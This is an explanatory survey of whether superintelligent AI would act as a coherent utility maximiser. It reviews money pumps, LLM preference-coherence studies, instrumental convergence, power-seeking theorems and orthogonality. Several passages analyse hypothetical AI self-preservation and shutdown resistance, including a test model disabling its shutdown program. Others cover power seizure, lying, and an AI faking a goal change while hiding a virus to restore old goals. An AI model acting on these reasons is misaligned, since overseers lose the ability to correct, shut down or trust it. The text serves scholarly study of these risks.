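An agent that breaks the axioms has a reason to change only if the flaw is likely to make it lose something. Bales used this to question whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation at all. To run a money pump, a trader must know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and make the offers in the right order. Suppose an agent with circular preferences about three stamps meets such a trader once in every 10,000 trades and loses three cents each time. It then loses an average of 0.0003 cents per trade. It could also keep its preferences and refuse to repeat the cycle of trades.

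Finding flaws also takes a lot of computing power. An agent that ranks 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs to compare and over 20 million groups of three in which its preferences might run in a circle. Beliefs are far harder to check, because a hundred statements that can each be true or false have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. An agent that checked its probabilities by going through every combination would need twice as much computing power for each statement it added. Faster methods exist for special cases, but no mind with finite resources could check everything it believes about the world.

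In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon began to develop *bounded rationality*, which means choosing as well as you can with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. He thought people often *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Breaking the axioms can be sensible for a bounded agent. If removing a flaw would cost a dollar's worth of computing, and the flaw will probably lose the agent only ten cents, then by expected utility theory's own standard the agent should leave it alone. A superintelligence could do far more checking than we can, but it would also have far more to check.

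Omohundro's defenders can accept much of this. He predicted only that systems would *approximate* rational behaviour, and a system has most reason to fix the inconsistencies that lose it the most. Exploitation could also become a greater danger if several superintelligences competed, because each would have rivals good at finding its mistakes. And human forecasters may not need the agent to be perfectly consistent. If a superintelligence had removed every flaw that people could find and that lost it money or resources, it would be sensible to treat it as rational when these were at stake, even if another superintelligence could still trick it.

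The pressure could also come from an AI's developers. Andrews proposed that they test a model on many made-up choices, measure how far its answers depart from the axioms, and penalize those departures in training. This doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the model or on the model improving itself. Andrews also cited 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed money pumps and guaranteed-loss bets against existing language models, so developers already have some reason to care about these departures.

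### Do AI systems become more coherent?

If Omohundro was right about the direction of change, more capable systems might already be closer to satisfying the axioms, even without rewriting themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked each model to choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". Because a model often gives different answers to the same question, the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

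They then looked for utilities that would explain the results. In their model, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$ that allows for noise. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, they measured the gap between the two averages against the combined noise:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the gap is 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking describes them.

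Larger models fit the theory better. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce circular preferences in 25 per cent of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

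These results support Omohundro on transitivity, but they are much weaker evidence about completeness. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it lacks a preference. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness, and larger models were more decisive. But to find the kind of gap Thornley described, a researcher would need to improve one option slightly and check whether the model still had no preference.

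Critics also pointed out that for some pairs, the order of the options affected the answer more than their content. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and interpreted this as indifference, since someone who doesn't care might always pick the first option. This is reasonable, but some of the apparent consistency in the models' preferences appears only after averaging. Another criticism was that the models were only answering questions about imaginary outcomes, so their answers had no consequences.

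Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, addressed this last objection by making models perform the tasks they chose. They gave 20 models choices between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences and stronger preferences overall. The models also tended to avoid tedious tasks, and more capable models did so more. Like the earlier researchers, Wang and colleagues found that the position of the options strongly affected several models' choices, and they had to correct for it.

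Other studies found that the same preferences are less stable than they look. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between outcomes from five models, varying the context in which each choice appeared, such as a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least.

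If a model traded at these rates, someone could profit by buying from it in one context and selling back to it in another, which is a money pump. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable preferences when they translated or reworded their questions, or placed them after long stretches of code, but none of those changes gave the model a different task. Andrews would test consistency only within a fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing someone else. That may be fair to language models, but it leaves open what counts as the agent, and Omohundro's argument works only if one agent bears all the losses and has a reason to stop them.

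In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model would work harder for outcomes it ranked highly. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. Then they told the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

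The models had room to improve. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to work hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have treated the promised funding as real, but they did not ignore the promises altogether, because promises to fund harmful causes made their work worse. A model can therefore have a coherent ranking of outcomes that does little to guide its work, and Omohundro's prediction depends on the ranking guiding action. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested decisions more directly. They asked models for their probabilities and choices, then worked out which goals would best explain both. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found only moderate coherence.

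### Systematic and random errors

A mind that maximises the wrong utility function would fail in a consistent direction, while one with no stable goal would fail differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. The title comes from an earlier suggestion by one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

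They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one another:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They used *error-incoherence* to mean variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on tasks that included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

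In every setting, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in the attempts with longer reasoning, although those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. In small models trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, consistent error (bias) fell much faster with size than random error (variance).

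A model can become more consistent overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has 10 units of error, half from bias and half from variance, and a larger one has 2 units, of which 1.6 come from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, so the larger model's remaining error is mostly random, but variance has fallen from 5 units to 1.6.

Random errors also don't show that a system breaks the axioms. A model with stable goals would still give varying answers to physics questions it couldn't solve. The results do count against the idea that capable AI systems will usually fail by skilfully pursuing one wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues expect more failures that resemble industrial accidents. They also found that averaging several attempts at a question cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent often can't undo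 an action and try again, but it can think through a decision several times before acting.

Hägele and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason to doubt that language models will become coherent optimisers. Language models are systems that move from one state to the next, and only a tiny fraction of all such systems steadily optimise one fixed goal. A system is therefore unlikely to become an optimiser by chance, but a deliberate search can still find a rare kind of system. Good chess programs are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and IBM built one because it set out to. How coherent a superintelligence would be depends on how strongly its training, its rivals and its own revisions select for coherence.

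The tasks in these experiments had clear right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warned that the results could differ where training had rewarded something else. More capable models would make fewer random errors and follow their training objective more closely, so a mistake in the objective itself would account for most of the remaining error.

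## Which means would it pursue whatever its ends?

Suppose one superintelligence wants to cure diseases, another to prove theorems and a third to make paperclips. Their final goals differ, but all three could use electricity and computers, and none could do much toward its goal after somebody switched it off. So we might be able to predict some of a mind's instrumental goals without knowing its final ones.

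Omohundro called these shared tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless something explicitly counteracted them. He wanted to show that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of his argument, describes a hypothetical robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if its owner unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop the owner from doing so.

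In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent feels and might resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file. Bostrom also expected the thesis to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they get better at noticing what would help them.

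### Five goals that are useful to almost anyone

Bostrom discussed five of these goals, and Omohundro had already argued for most of them. The chess robot illustrates *self-preservation*. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own life. But this doesn't hold when something else would serve the goal as well or better. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control. Software that can copy itself may also have little reason to protect any particular copy. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argued that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters for copies because, if a second robot would play the same games anyway,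 the first robot's survival may not promote the goal at all.

Bostrom considered *keeping one's final goals* even more basic than survival. If somebody rewrites a paperclip maker to want fewer paperclips, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the original agent has a reason to prevent the change. It can still revise its instrumental goals as it learns. Bostrom listed several exceptions. An agent that nobody trusts might get better deals by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others inspect its code to confirm this. An agent might also want to become more compassionate as an end in itself. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

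*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects this prediction altogether, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to its goals, because the old goal is no longer one of them. This may show that the agent isn't irrational, but it doesn't tell us what the agent will choose. An expected utility maximiser deciding whether to accept new goals would use its current utility function to score the futures with and without the change, and a future spent on other goals will usually score lower.

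*Better thinking* and information both help an agent make better decisions. Without a forecast, the farmer from earlier plants the hardy crop, for a utility of 6. With a perfect forecast, the farmer could get 10 from the delicate crop in the half of years when it will succeed and 6 from the hardy crop in the others, for an average of 8. The forecast is worth 2, so the farmer should not give up more than that to get it. An agent may also have little use for intelligence of its own, for instance if it has good advisers. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

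In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) gave another reason an AI might restrain itself. If an AI can improve itself only by creating a new AI, it faces the same control problem with its successor that people face with it. A paperclip-making AI that created another AI devoted to gaining power would be at the new AI's mercy, so it might choose not to create one. Gans acknowledged that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly or is certain it can control what it creates.

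*Better technology* lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. But whether it is worth having depends on the agent's situation. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have been right that the looms would harm them. Even a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that can prevent threats to its rule, might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier.

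*More resources* are useful because sufficiently advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom argued that self-copying spacecraft would let an agent gather distant resources with very little effort, since it would only have to build and launch one successful probe, which would build the rest. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the material for computers and defences. But this depends on the agent having the technology and on nobody else having taken the resources first. An agent whose final goal was to use as few resources as possible would be an exception.

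### Counting end states

All five arguments depend on what "most" goals would favour, but nobody has a list of possible goals to count. A toy example shows how mathematicians can deal with this problem. An agent must choose between two doors and cares only about which room it ends up in. The left door leads to room A, where it will stay for ever. The right door leads to a hub, from which it can enter room B, C or D and stay there. We don't know how much it values each room. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is B, C or D, so the agent will probably go right.

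We don't need to assume much about the values. Suppose they are 10, 6, 3 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four rooms, 6 put the 10 in room A and 18 put it in a room behind the hub. The split is the same for the largest of any four different numbers.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this reasoning to *Markov decision processes*. These are models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

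$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three.

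Their theorems apply when one option's possible futures include a relabelled copy of another's, as the three rooms behind the hub include a copy of room A. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller. The theorems don't guarantee odds as high as the three to one in the toy example, which come from that example's particular layout.

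In models like these, being shut down is often a state the agent can never leave, like room A. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, staying alive tends to be optimal across possible reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's normal scoring. They concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

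### What the theorems assume

The theorems count every shuffling of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues recognised that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

They also assumed that the agent acts optimally, which requires knowing how to use its options. You could buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which ticket it is. If the agent at the fork can't find the way to rooms C and D, the hub is worth less to it than the theorem implies.

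The results also depend on the environment. The models are finite, the agent can see exactly which state it is in, and the options must match closely enough for one to contain a copy of the other. Irregular chance events can easily break that match. Even when every condition holds, the more powerful position isn't always the best one to seek. For example, suppose a long route leads to a hub with three end states, and a shorter route leads to a hub with only two of those three. The first hub has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. A patient agent that still prefers to arrive sooner will take the long route only if the end state it most wants is missing from the second hub, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues warned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

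### Useful is not the same as pursued

Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people and about fairness. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, pointed out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain means are useful to the claim that agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, added that a prediction of catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

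Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne made a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people in them. This leaves open how much an agent would have to care. A slight concern for others could be enough to prevent a theft worth a few dollars but not one worth a galaxy.

Thorstad then argued that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish the stronger claim. An agent may resist shutdown because it wants to save whales or help people, so resisting shutdown doesn't mean it wants to disempower anyone. An agent also acts on the values it actually has. If it values room A most, it will go left, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would send it right.

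One of his objections adds a place called Dreamland to the toy example. It replaces room A, which stands for shutdown, with a network of ten rooms that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Ten of the thirteen end states are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting, most agents should go there. If that is right, developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. But the prediction may be wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the ten rooms are practically the same, and in that case the number of rooms was never a good guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

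This is a serious problem for counting states, since the answer depends on how we divide the world into states. It weakens Omohundro's original argument less, because a robot that wants to win chess games can't win any by counting sheep, whether it counts them in one room or ten. But his argument only applies to agents with goals in the outside world, and we can't learn how many superintelligences would have such goals by counting states.

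In *Instrumental Divergence*, another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, tested the thesis on an imaginary agent with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality alone would bias the agent towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and keeping its options open. But he thought these biases gave at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubted that disempowering humans would keep an agent's options open, because it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

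Critics objected that Gallow treated an agent's desires about different possible worlds as independent, whereas a realistic agent would value similar worlds similarly. They also questioned what he was comparing. In the toy example, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer room A to room B as the reverse, so comparing two complete plans shows no bias. The bias appears when we ask whether the best plan goes through the hub, because three of the four plans do. Gallow answered that it matters whether the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it or decides afresh at every step. He was not confident about what agents with random desires would do in the longer sequences of choices his critics had in mind.

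### When can we rank options by power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined how much of the thesis holds despite these objections. He assumed an agent that maximises expected utility and has goals, though we know almost nothing about what they are. Any utility function is possible, and the agent is no more likely to prefer one outcome than another. He defined an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can choose from.

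If one option leaves the agent every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to take it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, and a surviving agent can normally get the same result by doing nothing. If an option expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Enough extra money or computing power might come close to expanding the set this way.

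Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what such an agent will choose. To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. The agent can rule out one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. Or it can favour one of them, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The better option depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

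| | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

We can't say which option an agent will choose unless we know how many of the possible outcomes it likes. An agent that likes nearly all of them wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that likes almost none wants a better chance of getting the one it does like.

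The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any expected utility maximiser, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The agent might still not seek it if the attempt is risky or life is already good. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.3 from leaving things as they are, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. Tarsney therefore thought the thesis would predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it often means giving up a quiet life.

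Tarsney left two questions open. Some agents may dislike seeking power for its own sake, and we can't be certain that such an agent would take power even if it were offered for free. He suggested that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the general tendency to seek power might still hold. He also noted that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

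### Goals with limits

Giving an agent a modest goal doesn't always weaken these incentives, because the goal may not limit the means. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might be 99 per cent sure that it had counted correctly and that they all met the specification. A check could raise this to 99.9 per cent, and another to 99.99 per cent. Each check gains less than the one before, but if nothing in its utility function counts against checking, an expected utility maximiser will keep checking and may gather more resources to do so. Gans noted that it might also try to remove the threat that people will use up the paperclips. The goal would be much safer if the agent stopped once it was sure enough, or if its utility function penalised the use of resources.

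Time limits remove some incentives. A chess robot that cares only about games played before midnight has no reason to survive past midnight or to launch a probe that will reach another star in a thousand years. It still has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it at nine that evening. In the models of Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about the next state ignores everything after it. At the fork, it would compare room A with the hub, and if its values were random, it would be as likely to go left as right.

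Attitudes to risk can matter just as much. Suppose an agent can keep one planet safely or try to seize a galaxy, with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If it values the galaxy at 1 and the planet at 0.9, it will keep the planet, because the gamble's expected value is only 0.8. An agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity would value the planet at close to 0 and take the gamble. But the cautious agent has no such reason to hold back if expansion is safe and uses almost no resources. Bostrom expected that expansion would need very few resources once technology matured.

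### Reading the behaviour of AI systems

Thorstad looked for evidence of whether existing AI systems would pursue a goal by any available means. He used a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best language model, and asked whether it would do this. It refused, explaining that its purpose was to save lives without causing needless harm. He took this as a sign that advanced systems may understand the limits people leave unstated.

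However, what a system says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes clearly but worked no harder for the ones they ranked highly. Thorstad also described a much simpler agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, pursuing a means as if it were an end. Thorstad thought this unlikely in a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge. But if a system did come to treat power this way, it might seek power even when it had no use for it, and nobody could have predicted that from an argument about what most goals require.

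When an AI resists shutdown in a test, its motive can be unclear. Suppose a tester tells a model to solve ten problems, then announces that it will be shut down after the third. If the model disables the shutdown program and solves all ten, it might be protecting itself, giving priority to the instruction to finish, or treating the situation as a puzzle to beat. The tester could repeat the experiment with a clear statement that shutdown comes first. If the resistance stops, the model was probably trying to follow conflicting instructions. The tester could also announce that the shutdown will come after the tenth problem. A model that wants to survive only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist, but one that values survival for its own sake still would.

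## Can its final goals be predicted?

Economists usually start from what people want and predict what they will do. If the price of tea rises, an economist can predict that people will buy less of it without asking why anyone likes tea. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, point out that most economic theory takes an agent's utility function as given and assumes it never changes. This rarely causes trouble with human beings, because economists can survey them and watch what they buy, but nobody can do that with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

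Instrumental convergence doesn't let us predict a mind's final goals, because it concerns only the means to them. A mind that would gather energy whatever its final goals were could use it to run hospitals or to calculate digits of pi, and the difference would matter a great deal to everyone else.

Intuition is a poor guide to an AI's final goals. Bostrom noted that all human minds probably form a small cluster among the minds that could exist, and that even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have nearly identical brains. An intelligent alien might care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these. Forecasters have therefore looked for other evidence in what an AI's makers want, in intelligence itself, in the pressure of dealing with rivals, and in which goals tend to spread.

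### The makers' values

People will build the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should have some influence over what those minds want. Bostrom based a forecast on this in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He expected a superintelligence with advanced technology to be very good at making the world fit its values. We could therefore list the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and the world would probably end up with as much as possible of one of them. Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*, because the future would run along one of a few tracks to a fixed destination. If the winning value were pleasure, matter throughout the colonised part of space would gradually become whatever produces the most pleasure.

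The forecast works only if the makers give the superintelligence the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom treated failure as the exception, because it would take a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. By 2012 he had made the forecast conditional on the designers being able to engineer a mind that stably pursues the goal they chose. He also thought it would probably be technically easier to build a mind that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare.

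Even a small mistake in specifying an AI's goal could lead to a very different end state. Suppose a health ministry wants people to be well, and it gives an AI the goal of reducing the number of recorded illnesses. While the AI can do little except improve treatment, it will act much like an AI whose goal is to keep people well. Once it can control what doctors write down, the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop doctors from diagnosing anyone. So a complete list of tracks would have to include every goal that people might install by accident, and would be far longer than Bostrom's.

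A superintelligence that began as an em, a human mind emulated in software, might inherit its goals from the person it copied. Bostrom thought it could keep some of them even after its abilities improved greatly, but he warned that the copying or the improvements could corrupt them. Human goals also change without being corrupted. People sometimes decide to have a child because they expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children at the time.

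The track hypothesis also requires the winning value to stay the same. *Value lock-in* means that a set of goals becomes permanent because the agents who hold it can prevent any change. Most agents have a reason to preserve their final goals, as the last section explained, but lock-in also requires the power to do so. The values of one generation might then determine the rest of history. A version of Bostrom's list written in 1700 would probably have included the glory of royal families and left out the welfare of farm animals.

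### Would intelligence bring better goals?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He therefore rejected the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that making paperclips is pointless and choose something worthier. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which works for any goal. A navigation program can find the fastest route to a hospital or to a bank robber's hideout, and improving the program doesn't make it prefer hospitals. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

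Miller and colleagues illustrate the thesis with a paperclip maximiser that is about to turn you into paperclips but lets you argue for your life. If it has made a mathematical mistake, you can save yourself by pointing it out. But if it reasons well and understands the world, you can only persuade it by showing that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

The opposing view is that intelligent minds would converge on moral truth. This view assumes that there are moral facts, so that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, just as seven is prime. A mind that was better than ours at discovering every other kind of fact should then be better at discovering these. The view also assumes that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If both assumptions are true, superintelligences that fully understood morality would come to share many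 goals.

Some preferences look like mistakes. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. If he was right, what we want can be irrational, as well as how we pursue it.

David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, and if he was right, the argument for convergence fails. But Bostrom didn't want to rely on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, a mind might have a stronger desire, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming moral beliefs. For example, the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could still be an excellent planner, booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

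A defender of convergence could answer that such minds don't *fully* understand morality. This protects the claim about moral truth but weakens the forecast. A superintelligence could know what people call wrong well enough to predict their behaviour, yet have no motive to avoid those acts itself. The argument doesn't show that good planning requires any deeper understanding.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so it doesn't predict which ones people will build. Manufacturers could paint a car almost any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey. Similarly, the people who build superintelligences might nearly always give them goals close to human ones. The thesis implies only that we shouldn't infer that a mind will be kind from its intelligence.

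### Changing goals to influence others

An agent that has to deal with others may have a reason to change its own goals. Omohundro and Bostrom noticed this, and Miller and colleagues developed it into a prediction. An AI would judge such a change by its current goals. In most cases, the change would benefit it only if it cared how others treated it and they could see at least part of its utility function.

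An AI can sometimes serve its old goals better by replacing them than by keeping them and acting as if they had changed, because others react to the change itself. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you want. Acting as if you had changed wouldn't satisfy him, because he can use the scanner to check.

Promises provide a less violent example. Suppose an AI gains 10 units of utility if Alice helps it, and Alice loses 2 by helping. The AI promises her a reward that is worth 3 to her, but it would lose 3 by giving it. Once she has helped, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. Now suppose Alice first sees the AI rewrite its utility function so that it loses 5 if it breaks a promise. The AI will now prefer losing 3 to losing 5, so Alice helps.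 By its original utility function, the AI ends up with 7 instead of 0.

People often solve this problem with reputation, because someone who cheats today will find fewer partners tomorrow. Miller and colleagues thought reputation would work less well for agents that can rewrite themselves. An AI that had cheated one partner could regain the trust of future partners by changing its utility function, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Refusing to make the change would also look suspicious, just as a defendant would seem guilty for refusing to cast a truth-telling spell on himself if everyone could cast one.

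An AI isn't always better off being honest, though. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. If the attacker knows that the AI can't lie, the AI will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that it is weak and destroy it. This will happen half the time. If the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 50 on average and the AI that can lie loses 10. If the castle is worth only 15, the honest AI does better, with an average loss of 7.5. To predict which goal an AI would adopt, we would therefore need to know what situations it expected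 to face.

Miller and colleagues made their boldest prediction about a scenario of extreme competition, in which many AIs fight over the resources they need to survive, have the same technology, don't coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Let $p$ be the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by being a trustworthy ally, and suppose a higher $p$ brings in more resources. If most AIs have a $p$ of 0.5, one that raises it to 0.6 will gain at the others' expense, and they must match it or die. Any AI can then gain by raising $p$ again, so $p$ approaches 1 and the AIs give up nearly everything they originally wanted. Similarly, firms under perfect competition eventually compete away all their profits.

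This process need not produce a single set of goals, because the best goals may depend on what everyone else wants. For example, suppose each AI is either aggressive or passive. When two passive AIs meet, they get 2 each. When an aggressive one meets a passive one, the aggressive one gets 4 and the passive one gets 0. Two aggressive ones fight and get −1 each. If a fraction $q$ of the population is aggressive, an aggressive AI gets $4 - 5q$ on average and a passive one gets $2 - 2q$. These are equal when $q = 2/3$, so the population settles at two-thirds aggressive and one-third passive.

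The AIs could also agree to limit $p$, though each would be tempted to cheat. Or two of them could adopt parts of each other's goals. If a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both came to value the two products equally, neither original goal would disappear. A careful AI might also refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original utility function. Otherwise, two changes, each made for good reasons at the time, could turn it against its original goal. The former paperclip maximiser could then meet a powerful AI that loved thumbtacks and hated paperclips, and agree to hate paperclips too because the alliance would produce so many thumbtacks.

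An AI would usually prefer to fake the change in its goals. It could even make a real change and hide a virus near its code that would restore the old goals later. Other agents would expect such tricks and demand evidence that is hard to fake. If they couldn't get it, the AI would gain little by changing. If the AI could sign enforceable contracts, it could make its promises credible without changing its goals.

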